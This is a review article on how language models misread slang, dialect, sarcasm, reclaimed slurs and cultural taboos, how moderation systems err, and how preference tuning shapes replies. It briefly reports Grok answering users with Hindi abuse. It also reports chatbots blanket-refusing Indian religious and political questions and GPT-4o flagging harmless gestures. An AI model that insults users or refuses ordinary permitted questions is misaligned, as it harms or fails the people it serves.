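A word can also be old and familiar in one country but rare in the training text. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested seven small models on 313 slang expressions from Australian English, such as "smoko" (a tea or cigarette break), and 64 from Indian English, such as "prepone" (to move an event earlier). The researchers took example sentences from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 1,492 short scenes. They removed the slang and asked the models to restore it.

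The models supplied the exact missing expression only 2% of the time. Telling them that the answer was Australian or Indian slang raised this to 4%. When choosing among four expressions, they were right 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The two lowest figures are weak evidence about comprehension. In one test sentence, the speaker would rather ride on the blank than take the stairs. "Lift" and "escalator" both fit, but a model got credit only for producing the exact slang word that the researchers had removed. The task therefore measures whether a model will use regional slang rather than whether it understands someone who does.

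The same problem affects the examples of errors. When the missing phrase was "maggot bag", Australian slang for a meat pie, a model called Olmo filled the gap with "pie". Dilsiz and colleagues label this "literalisation", but Olmo could not have misread a phrase that was missing from its input. It inferred the meaning from the scene and used the ordinary word. It also wrote "behemoth" for "absolute unit", a very large person, which keeps the meaning and loses only the slang.

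Other answers do suggest that the model had misunderstood the scene:

| Missing expression | Meaning | Olmo's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "bogan" | An unsophisticated person from a working-class background | "heavy metal band" |
| "a kangaroo loose in the top paddock" | Not very bright | "more to this picture" |
| "amber fluid" | Beer | "34" |

Native speakers sorted 120 of Olmo's worst answers by type. In 35, Olmo used a plainer or more general expression. Another 47 suited the topic but changed the meaning or misjudged the situation, and 38 were incoherent or unrelated. Half of those 38 came from the Australian sentences on Urban Dictionary. Because the researchers picked the worst answers, these proportions do not describe the model's errors in general.

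The multiple-choice task is better evidence of what the models know. For example, one question offers "mossie", "gonski", "ripping" and "munted" to complete the sentence "I just got bitten by a ____". Grammar rules out some of these, but it helps to know that a mossie is a mosquito. The models averaged 54% on Indian slang and 44% on Australian slang. Dilsiz and colleagues suggest that the training text may contain more Indian usage, or usage closer to it. The particular words may also explain the difference, since the Indian list is short and a reader can work out "prepone" from "postpone".

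None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, and larger ones do much better at recognising slang. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had little trouble with well-documented English slang in *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025). Given a slang expression in a sentence and four possible definitions, it chose correctly for 98.9% of entries from the Online Slang Dictionary and 91.3% of slang from film subtitles. The dictionary may have been in its training data, and having the sentence and a list of answers may also have helped.

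### Old words with new senses

Both Korean tests leave out old words with new senses, because it is hard to establish when a new sense began. Such words pose a particular risk because, unlike new words, they look familiar, so a model can apply the everyday meaning of "bear" without any sign that it is wrong.

In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) studied several words of this kind in queer slang, including "bear", "tea" and "drag". They searched sentences from Urban Dictionary for 118 terms and removed sentences that used a term in an unrelated sense or were vulgar or hostile. That left 1,024 sentences covering 77 terms. Four models then defined the terms, with or without the sentence, and with or without a prompt identifying the term as queer slang.

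The automatic scores differ little between models, partly because they measure similarity to a reference definition, so a correct definition in different words can score lower. The researchers also checked 200 definitions by hand. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw only the term, 70% of its definitions were correct. When it also saw the sentence and the hint about the community, all of them were correct. Llama 4 Scout rose from 64% to 90%, and the rest of its definitions were partly correct.

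The hand check compared only these two conditions, so it does not show how much the sentence or the hint contributed separately. Either one alone usually improved the automatic scores about as much as both did.

The improvement also overstates how much the models had misunderstood. If someone asks what "bear" means without giving any context, "a large animal" is a sensible answer, but this test counted it as wrong. In those cases, the sentence and the hint clarified the question rather than correcting a misreading. In other cases, the models did not know the word but worked out its meaning from the sentence, as both did with "lesbotorium".

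These conditions were fairly easy, because the researchers had removed the hostile sentences and a memorisation check suggested that Claude had seen more than half of the rest during training. Some definitions also had the main meaning right but left out social information that a user would need before repeating the term, such as its origin in African American or Latinx queer communities or its history as a reclaimed slur.

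When models invent slang, they reuse existing words much less than people do. Wu and Sun had GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B invent slang and compared it with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary. The dictionary has a fairly even mix of newly coined and reused words, but both models coined new words far more often than they reused old ones. People's slang was often about sex, money or attractive people, while GPT-4o's definitions often used words such as "energy", "playful" and "laughter".

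Wu and Sun suggest that training models to avoid offensive replies may have steered them away from taboo subjects, although they did not test this. Their results do show that reading and writing slang are separate skills, because GPT-4o recognised nearly all the dictionary's slang but wrote slang that was noticeably different. If developers use model-written slang to train or test other models, the examples will contain too few ordinary words with new senses and too little of what people use slang to talk about.

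Models imitate people's new words more closely when they are given the parts to combine. When Kim and colleagues gave models the parts that Koreans had used to build a new word, the models combined them by the same method in 82% of cases, but seldom produced exactly the same word.

### Praise and mockery in the same words

"Let him cook" can be sincere or sarcastic, and the words alone do not show which. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language*, give a gaming example of each. In one conversation, players admire a streamer's building skills, one says "let him cook", and another predicts that he will win the tournament. In the other, a player scoffs that someone "thinks he can 1v1 me", meaning beat the speaker one-on-one. A friend answers "Let him cook" with a laugh, and a row of skull emojis follows.

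"You ate that up" similarly changes meaning with context. It is warm praise under pictures of someone's art, but it becomes mockery under a selfie when one commenter adds "ig" ("I guess") and a skull emoji, another joins in, and the person deletes the post. A moderator who knows only the dictionary meaning would read the mocking comment as a compliment.

Mehta and Giunchiglia collected 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, people born from 2010 to 2024. They asked 18 parents, 12 professional moderators, 24 young people aged 11 to 14, and four models to explain what each expression meant, how its meaning varied between settings, and whether it could be harmful. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers.

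| | Basic meaning | Differences between settings | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Parents | 68 | 42 | 35 |
| Moderators | 72 | 45 | 38 |
| Claude | 68 | 56 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 64 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemini | 62 | 49 | 36 |
| Llama 3 | 58 | 42 | 33 |

The last column combines harassment masked by friendly or neutral words and other risks. Models and adults both missed most of the potential harm, and Claude did slightly better than the professional moderators. The models took the expression "is it acoustic", an insult that plays on "autistic", as neutral.

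The young people's lead is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. The researchers scored the models against interpretations that young people had approved, so young participants were likely to agree with those answers. The models also had to list what "let him cook" might mean and what harm it might do without seeing any surrounding conversation. That is a different task from noticing the skull emojis and recognising that a particular player is being mocked.

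These models are now several generations old. Current ones may well do better when they can see the whole exchange, since Gemini-3.5-Flash caught nearly all the irony in Cao and colleagues' comedy dialogues. Scripted irony comes with a set-up, though, while a comment under a selfie may be just five words and an emoji. The newer slang tests, by Kim and colleagues and by Denitto and Savoldi, used models from 2026, but they tested whether models could define words, choose them or explain how people formed them, so a model could do well on them and still miss mockery.

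### Does looking a word up help?

A chatbot with web search can look up words newer than its training text. Kim and colleagues report that search narrows the gap between older and newer Korean words but does not close it. Lee and colleagues recommend retrieving examples of a word in use, but they did not test a search system.

Their experiments with example sentences suggest why search falls short. The researchers had checked that each sentence used the word in the intended sense, which a search engine does not do, but the commercial models in Kim and colleagues' test still failed to define more than two thirds of the words from after their cutoffs. A search may turn up a definition, which would help more than an example, but only if someone has written a good one.

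Many of the available definitions of slang are poor. Dilsiz and colleagues took 2,540 Australian and 940 Indian expressions from Wiktionary and their definitions from Urban Dictionary. Expert reviewers rejected 2,227 of the Australian entries and 876 of the Indian ones as irrelevant or incorrect. Denitto and Savoldi found that 58% of the sentences containing their search terms used them in a sense other than the one they were looking for. A model that searched for "bear" and relied on the first few results could easily get the wrong meaning.

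The model also has to detect when a search is needed. "Gapbunssa" is an obvious term to look up, but "let him cook" consists of three common words. If a model interprets them as encouragement, nothing prompts it to search. Even if it did, it would find that the phrase can be praise or mockery, and it would still have to work out which one this speaker meant.

Models can also pick the right word for a sentence without being able to define it. In Kim and colleagues' test, the commercial models chose the correct word for a gap 83% of the time when the word dated from after their training cutoffs, but they could define only 11% of such words on their own. They may have chosen correctly by ruling out the other three options. A chatbot may therefore seem to follow a conversation that contains words it can define only vaguely.

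*Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (Ki, Hou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a definition may do little to help people judge whether slang is used appropriately. The researchers asked 234 fluent but non-native English speakers to learn eight expressions, including "delulu" and "reheat nachos", which means to produce a lesser version of an earlier song or album. Participants saw each expression in a social media post. Some received no other help, while others received a dictionary page or one of three kinds of help from GPT-4.1: a definition, a simpler version of the post, or an explanation with examples of use.

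The participants then wrote messages to an imaginary friend. Native speakers gave higher ratings to messages from participants who had read the AI explanation than to messages from those who had received no help. But no form of help significantly changed how well participants judged whether other people's messages used the expression appropriately. They judged only two messages for each expression, so the study could have missed a small improvement. Participants also tended to overestimate how well their own messages would come across to native speakers.

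## What offensive outputs follow when a model misreads someone?

Some misreadings only waste the user's time, such as when a chatbot answers the mother's question about the holiday with a date. In others, the model may cause offence by swearing at the user, talking down to them, recommending something that people around them consider an insult, or treating a harmless remark as abuse. Journalists and researchers have documented all four, but models have also offended people whose messages they had interpreted correctly.

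### Returning abuse

In March 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for a list of the "10 best mutuals" (accounts that follow each other). Grok did not answer at first, and the user made harsh comments. The chatbot then replied in Hindi with slang and abuse, according to The Week's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses*. India's IT ministry contacted X to find out why.

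In *When AI chatbots talk up a storm in India*, Aryan (2025) describes the user's expletive as a joke. Other users soon found that Grok would swear in Hindi and other Indian languages if they phrased their questions that way. A senior official compared Grok to a child who repeats adults' swear words without understanding them, and attributed the swearing to its training on posts from X.

Grok swore at people who had sworn at it, which is evidence against a misreading, because it had at least recognised their style and matched it. It also described its answers as "real and unfiltered", though a chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence of what its developers intended. Many users liked these answers. *Unfiltered with Grok* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that Indians were using the chatbot for laughs because of its casual tone.

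Grok may still have mistaken the first user's joke for real hostility, which would be an inference error. But friends who trade insults also answer a joking insult with another, so Grok could have given the same reply after reading the user correctly. A norm error is more likely. Replies on X are public, and one that amuses the person who provoked it can offend others who see it.

The official told Aryan that the government had powers under sections 69 and 79 of the Information Technology Act, but would first have to establish whether Grok had broken the law. Neither the ministry nor xAI answered Kapoor's questions in April.

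Earlier chatbots had caused offence in India without swearing. ChatGPT once joked about a god of one religion while avoiding figures from other faiths, and some Indians accused it of singling out that religion. Aryan reports that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini have since avoided jokes and questions about Indian religion and politics. Avoiding these subjects prevents such offence, but it doesn't make the model better at interpreting them, and people with serious questions get no answer.

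### Condescension and stereotypes

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, informal messages in standard American English, standard British English and eight other varieties: AAVE and the English of India, Ireland, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Scotland and Singapore. Native speakers of each variety rated the replies on five-point scales. The table shows how GPT-3.5's average ratings for the other eight varieties differed from its ratings for the two standard ones.

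| Quality of the reply | Difference from replies to standard English |
|---|---|
| Demeaning content | 25% more |
| Stereotyping | 19% more |
| Condescension | 15% more |
| Comprehension of the message | 9% worse |
| Naturalness | 8% worse |
| Respect | 10% better |

These percentages compare average ratings, so they do not mean that a quarter of the replies were demeaning. Raters found the replies to Indian and Jamaican English the most demeaning, and those to Jamaican and Singaporean English especially condescending. Replies to AAVE were no more stereotyping than replies to standard English, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had found covert prejudice against AAVE speakers in models' judgements about jobs and crime.

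GPT-3.5 mostly replied in standard American English, whatever variety of English the user wrote in. Telling it to match the user's style made some ratings worse. For the eight non-standard varieties, raters judged that its replies stereotyped 10% more and showed 6% less comprehension. A Singaporean rater called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply "slightly cringeworthy".

GPT-4 was better at imitation than GPT-3.5. Under the same instruction, its replies to these varieties scored 10% higher on comprehension and 7% higher on warmth, but also 14% higher on stereotyping, so better comprehension did not prevent this norm error. Stereotyping rose even more for the two standard varieties, by 39%, which shows that exaggerated imitation also affected speakers of dialects that are not stigmatised.

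Part of the gap between varieties may reflect the kind of message rather than the dialect, because the standard English messages came from Reddit forums about American and British cities, while most of the others came from personal letters, tweets or text messages. Different people also rated each variety, and most of them lived in Europe or North America, so a rater of Nigerian English may have lived far from Nigeria. The comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 avoids most of these problems, because the same raters judged both models' replies to similar messages.

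### Breaches of etiquette and taboo

Crossed fingers mean good luck in the United States but can offend people in parts of Vietnam, especially women. Richard Nixon offended people in South America by making the "OK" sign with both hands. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) covers 288 gesture-country pairs, drawn from 25 gestures and 85 countries. For each pair, about five people from the country's region judged how offensive the gesture would be there.

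The researchers first asked AI systems about gestures directly. GPT-4o flagged 87% of the offensive gestures but also 58% of the inoffensive ones. DALL-E 3, an image generator, refused only 10.7% of requests to show an offensive gesture. The researchers then described only a gesture's purpose, such as wishing someone luck in Vietnam. DALL-E 3 was wrong in 84.1% of these cases and GPT-4o in 82.8%, because they defaulted to the American gesture where it would offend.

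GPT-4o's results look like an inference error, since it flagged most offensive gestures when asked about them but then failed to avoid them. However, it also flagged most of the harmless gestures, so some of its correct warnings probably came from general caution. It may never have learned what crossed fingers mean in Vietnam, which would be a knowledge gap. The official answers are also debatable, because a gesture counted as offensive if even one person called it hateful, and the judges came from the wider region, not necessarily the country in question.

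Local taboos cover much more than gestures. In *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,448 prompts about life in Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Local teams wrote the prompts instead of translating an existing Western test. Each prompt pairs a short text with a picture, and the two are meant to be troubling only in combination.

One prompt pairs the question "Should I gift this?" with an image of a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as "attending a funeral", so the gift is taboo. If a model approves the gift, nobody is in danger, but the user could badly offend the recipient. Parrish and colleagues therefore scored safety and cultural appropriateness separately. Packing an e-cigarette for a trip to Singapore, by contrast, counts as a safety problem because importing one is illegal there.

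The table gives some of the scores for three open models, which the researchers do not name. Zero is the best score and one is the worst.

| Language and place | Model A: safety | Model A: culture | Model B: safety | Model B: culture | Model C: safety | Model C: culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, India | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Korean, Korea | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
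| English, Pakistan | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| English, Singapore | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| English, Taiwan | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.53 |

All three models did worse on culture than on safety in every place and language tested. But the individual scores are rough because other language models assigned them. The scoring models missed about two thirds of the violations that human raters found in the better-behaved systems.

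Some failures occurred because the model misidentified what was in the picture. Parrish and colleagues also tested three leading commercial models on a smaller set of prompts. All three mistook camphor cubes for sugar when asked in Tamil, "Can I eat this?" One mistook a poisonous fruit for an unripe mango and explained how to cook it in a curry. Other failures came from weak command of the language. Fewer than 2% of the open models' English replies were badly ungrammatical, compared with 18 to 29% of their replies in the local languages other than Traditional Chinese.

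The clock prompt, "Should I gift this?", omits where the user and the recipient live. A model may have learned the taboo and have no reason to mention it, and a warning would puzzle most people who want to give someone a clock. Parrish and colleagues found that models' answers changed when the prompt included the place or the hazard. A bad answer to the original prompt therefore doesn't show whether the model hadn't learned the custom, failed to apply it, or had too little information about whom it was advising.

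### Harmless speech treated as abuse

The automated systems that social media companies use to find hateful posts have trouble with reclaimed slurs, because the same word can express friendship or contempt. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied 300 posts from social media and existing collections of hate speech. A hundred contained a slur against Black people, a hundred a slur against gay men, and a hundred an insult to women that some women use among themselves.

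Twenty-one members of the affected communities judged the posts, each working on one of the three words. They saw only the text and said whether the word was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and what kind of reclaimed use it would be if the author belonged to the community. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post if a community member had written it, and whether they would if an outsider had.

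They often disagreed about whether a word was derogatory, with agreement ranging from 0.19 to 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed even less about reclaimed use, at 0.05 to 0.18. In one case, two people read a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways because one thought of Beyoncé's album and the other saw only nonsense.

Chance and colleagues then compared these judgements with Perspective API, a Google service that scores how likely a text is to be abusive. The table shows the average gap between that score and the share of community members who would report the post, where zero would be a perfect match.

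| Word in the post | If the author belongs to the community | If the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Slur against Black people | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Slur against gay men | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Insult to women | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| All posts | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Perspective API's scores for the slur against Black people were about right if outsiders had written the posts and much too high if Black people had. No post with this word scored below 0.40. Chance and colleagues conclude that the service treats authors as outsiders, but their conclusion rests mainly on this one word. For the slur against gay men, the scores were almost equally far off whether insiders or outsiders had written the posts, and for the insult to women, they fit insiders slightly better. The study did not test chatbots or other large language models.

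Some errors suggest gaps in knowledge. One post called smoking twenty cigarettes at once insane, using a British word for cigarettes that is also a slur. Perspective API's score for the post was 0.70 higher than the share of people who would have reported it. It also scored a post that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname too high.

Better knowledge would not fix the rest. Suppose that 10% of community members would report a certain post by a Black author, and 80% would report the same post by an outsider. A system given only the text has to give both posts the same score. A score of 0.8 suits the outsider but is far too high for the Black author, and the average, 0.45, is wrong for both. Even a reader who understood the slur perfectly would have to guess, because the text does not identify its author. The system lacks information it needs to settle the meaning, which is a different problem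 from a knowledge gap or an inference error.

People on a social network can often fill this gap using the author's profile, friends and earlier posts. A moderation system could use the same clues, but Chance and colleagues oppose systems that predict who belongs to which group, because such systems would make surveillance easier.

Models may also misuse information about who is speaking. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that signals of a speaker's ethnicity could change a model's verdict on whether a remark was hateful. Verdicts changed more often for some ethnic groups than for others, and less often in larger models. A changed verdict can be correct, for example when the speaker is reclaiming a slur. But it would be unfair for a model to judge some groups more harshly than others for ordinary remarks.

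### Why policies and definitions fall short

Google is retiring Perspective API, and platforms are replacing services like it with language models that follow written policies. In principle, a company could write an exception for reclaimed slurs into its policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how well this works on the same 300 posts, comparing four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) with four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard).

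The researchers compared each system's output with the community members' majority verdict on whether a use was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems scored between -0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly all did worse than chance on the slur against Black people. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions.

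Systems built for moderation did no better as a group than general-purpose models. Whether a platform could change a system's instructions mattered more. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard learned their policies in training, so a platform cannot change them with a new prompt. Llama Guard's policy covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of characteristics such as race. Friendly use of a slur between members of the same group does neither, so the policy leaves room for it, but the system still flagged many such posts as hate.

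WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers designed it to detect harmful requests to chatbots, so this result is not a fair measure of how well it does that. But a platform that used it to screen posts would remove all of this speech.

The other six systems accept written instructions. Chance and Chang gave five of them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, and told the sixth, ShieldGemma, that reclaimed language did not violate its policy. Four systems then got better at identifying reclaimed uses, while Llama 3 and WildChat got worse.

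ShieldGemma improved the most. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reclaimed uses a system finds with how often it is right when it reports one, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But it had mainly become more lenient. Its estimated probability that a post broke the policy fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang describe this as a uniform drop that did not help the system tell the two apart. Still, the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, so the instruction may have helped a little while letting more real abuse through.

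The definitions also changed how models explained their verdicts. The explanations had mentioned details such as emoji and hashtags, but now they repeated words from the definitions, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", whichever slur was involved. "Reclamatory" became the most characteristic word in explanations of derogatory verdicts on the slur against Black people. Chance and Chang take this to mean that models recite a definition instead of reasoning with it. But the word could be just as prominent if models were correctly writing "this is not a reclamatory use", so the verdicts are better evidence than the wording of the explanations.

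A definition can specify that camaraderie makes a use reclaimed, but the model still has to detect camaraderie in a stranger's post of perhaps six words. Some of the improvement may have come from information about the author rather than from the definitions. The longer prompt also instructed models to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the human judges had done, a fact missing from the text itself. The shorter prompt didn't mention the author.

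Even with that fact, no system came close to matching the community's verdicts. The community members had often disagreed with one another, which made their verdicts a shaky standard. The test also did not include the leading models of 2026, which might do better.

### Missed abuse and wrongly flagged speech

A moderation system typically scores each post, and the platform acts on posts that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also removes more harmless posts. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services both miss abuse and flag harmless posts.

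In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most sentences combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, sometimes with a call to act against the group. They also included positive and neutral sentences to measure how often the systems raised false alarms.

On the hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.94 for the French company Mistral's moderation service to 0.51 for Perspective API. Mistral's service flagged sentences that scored above about 0.63, while OpenAI's flagged them from about 0.40. Whether a post stays up can therefore depend on which moderation service the platform uses.

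Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective API averaged about 0.1. Mistral's results fit the expected trade-off, since it caught the most abuse and raised more false alarms than most. Perspective API's results don't fit, because it gave hateful sentences the lowest scores of all the systems and still gave harmless ones unusually high scores. When a platform adjusts one system's threshold, it trades missed abuse against false alarms, but a more accurate system can reduce both.

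The scores also varied by target. Hateful sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.82 and those about race 0.79, but those about class averaged only 0.58 and those about education 0.56. A platform that used a single threshold would leave up more insults about poverty than about race. Some of that difference may be deliberate, because many definitions of hate speech do not cover class or education.

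The systems disagreed about slurs in friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Fasching and Lelkes treat these sentences as hidden hate speech, which is reasonable if an outsider wrote them, but the low score would be more accurate if a Black author wrote one affectionately. The test sentences are artificial and have no author, so the test cannot show which system judged them better.

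The two errors usually hurt different people. The target has to read abuse that a system misses, while the author of harmless speech loses a post or an account when the system flags it. With reclaimed slurs, both errors can hurt the same community, because the people a slur targets are also the people who reclaim it. A strict system removes their conversations, and a lenient one leaves up attacks on them. Both kinds of system can miss harassment in friendly words, such as the mocking comments that young people leave under selfies.

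One person Chance and colleagues interviewed described losing a Facebook Marketplace account because the word "trans" appeared in their profile. Others avoid such penalties by replacing letters with asterisks or using substitute words. People can also use these tricks to hide abuse from the same filters.

Platforms can also remove fewer posts by searching less for hate speech. Meta removed about 2.6 million hateful posts from Facebook and Instagram in the last quarter of 2025, down from 13.2 million a year earlier, according to an Al Jazeera article republished as Dominican Republic Post's *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* (2026). The company had moved away from detecting hate speech itself and towards relying on users to report it. That probably spares some harmless posts, but it leaves more of the work of finding abuse to the people who see it, including its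 targets.

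## How is human feedback supposed to correct these failures?

In preference tuning, raters can reject a reply without stating the rule it broke. This makes the method attractive for teaching customs that people follow but cannot explain. For example, a rater can reject a curt refusal just because it sounds rude. Whether the model learns the custom depends on who else rated the replies and which replies the model produced.

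### From comparisons to a tuned model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it from GPT-3. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they then sampled four to nine replies and had a rater rank them, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

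Next they used the comparisons to train a reward model. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for such data, connects the reward model's scores, or rewards, to raters' choices. If two replies to the same prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, it predicts:

P(rater prefers reply 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards, which equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks reply 1. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices will favour reply 1, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

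A reward model trained on rankings learns which replies raters prefer, so its scores have no zero point that separates acceptable replies from offensive ones. If a rater compares two replies that both insult the user, the ranking shows only which one the rater minded less. InstructGPT's raters also ticked boxes for problems such as denigrating a protected group, but Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on the rankings rather than these labels.

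In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to maximise:

average reward − β × average of log(new probability / starting probability)

Both averages are over the replies that the new model writes. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its size. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kinds of replies on which the reward model is accurate. It also helps to stop the chatbot from settling on a single high-scoring answer. The best possible solution has a simple form:

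new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt add up to 1. It cancels when one reply's probability is divided by another's, so training multiplies the odds between the two replies by exp(reward gap / β). The smaller β is, the further raters' preferences can move the model from its starting point.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same solution in reverse. Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities:

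reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + β × log Z

Z again cancels when two replies answer the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula can then predict a rater's choice from the chatbot's probabilities alone, so developers can train the chatbot directly on the recorded choices. For each pair, they minimise:

loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio of the preferred reply − β × log-ratio of the rejected reply)

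A reply's log-ratio is log(new probability / starting probability), and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Each update makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes for pairs that the chatbot currently ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the starting model's probabilities in the formula serve the same purpose as a penalty, so DPO has no separate one. DPO is simpler to run, but it learns from the same choices under the same assumptions, so disagreement among raters affects it too.

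### When two groups want different replies

Suppose a user asks how to decline a dinner invitation. Reply 1 is "Sorry, I can't make it." Reply 2 is "That's so kind, let me see, I'll try." In Singh and colleagues' Hindi test, open models mistook this kind of polite refusal for a promise. Raters in group A find reply 1 honest and choose it with probability 0.7. Raters in group B find it cold and choose it with probability 0.1.

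If group A supplies 80% of the ratings, the pooled preference for reply 1 is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the reward gap is log(0.58 / 0.42) = +0.32. If each group supplies half, the preference is 0.40 and the gap is −0.41. The last column of the table shows how often the tuned model would choose reply 1 over reply 2 if both were equally likely before tuning and β were 0.1.

| Ratings from group A | Pooled preference for reply 1 | Reward gap | Reply 1 after tuning |
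|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | +0.85 | Over 99% |
| 80% | 0.58 | +0.32 | 96% |
| Two thirds | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Half | 0.40 | −0.41 | 2% |
| None | 0.10 | −2.20 | Under 1% |

The replies and the two groups' opinions are the same in every row. Only the mix of raters changes, and the result flips when group A's share passes two thirds. Training also exaggerates the majority's preference when β is low. In the second row, the tuned model would give reply 1 in 58% of cases with β at 1, which matches how often the raters chose it, and in 96% of cases with β at 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, which would make the effect stronger still, although real training stops short of the theoretical optimum.

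If the chatbot gives everyone the same reply, one group gets the reply it usually rejects. Group B rejects reply 1 nine times out of ten, and group A rejects reply 2 seven times out of ten. Recruiting more raters from group B changes which group is disappointed. With equal numbers of users in each group, always giving reply 2 would match a user's choice 60% of the time, while giving each group its favourite would raise that to 80%.

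A reward model can serve both groups because its input includes the prompt as well as the reply. It can learn a gap near −2.20 for prompts that mention, for example, an invitation from an aunt in Lucknow, and one near +0.85 for prompts that point to group A. But the clue has to be in the text, and the people who rate those prompts have to know what the aunt expects. If most of them choose by their own taste instead, the reward model will learn their taste. When the user gives no clue, the chatbot can't determine which reply fits, but it could offer both or ask.

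*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is usually hidden context. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, the reward model ranks replies by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average probability that raters prefer it to the alternatives.

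A comparison records which reply a rater prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms students who need the money.

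Suppose 80% of users gain one point from the change and 20% lose ten. Users are 1.2 points worse off on average, yet 80% of the comparisons favour the change. A joke that mildly amuses most raters and humiliates a few could win most comparisons in the same way.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls one expected result of such averaging "minority erasure". It also warns, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do, that raters who understand the rule can gain influence by misreporting their preferences. Researchers have proposed reward models that record disagreement instead of averaging it away.

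### When the model rarely writes a good reply

Because the solution multiplies each reply's starting probability, feedback reweights the replies the model can already write. Suppose a fitting reply starts out 500 times less likely than a poor one. To become equally likely, it needs a reward advantage of β × log 500, or about 6.2β. Raters would have to prefer the fitting reply 99.8% of the time if β is 1, but only 65% of the time if β is 0.1.

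In theory, then, a modest majority of raters can make a rare reply more likely, but raters may never see that reply. If those two replies were the only possibilities, a sample of four would include the fitting one for about 0.8% of prompts, and a sample of nine for about 1.8%. For the other prompts, raters would compare only poor replies. The reward model might still score the fitting reply highly because it resembles good replies to other prompts, but the score would help only if the chatbot produced that reply during reinforcement learning. DPO in its basic form trains only on pairs that developers have already collected.

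Developers can avoid some of this by having people write good replies for fine-tuning, or by generating more varied candidate replies. If the model has never learned a word, such as the Korean "gapbunssa", the correct definition may appear in far fewer than one in 500 replies, and rating more poor guesses will not supply it.

### What has to go right

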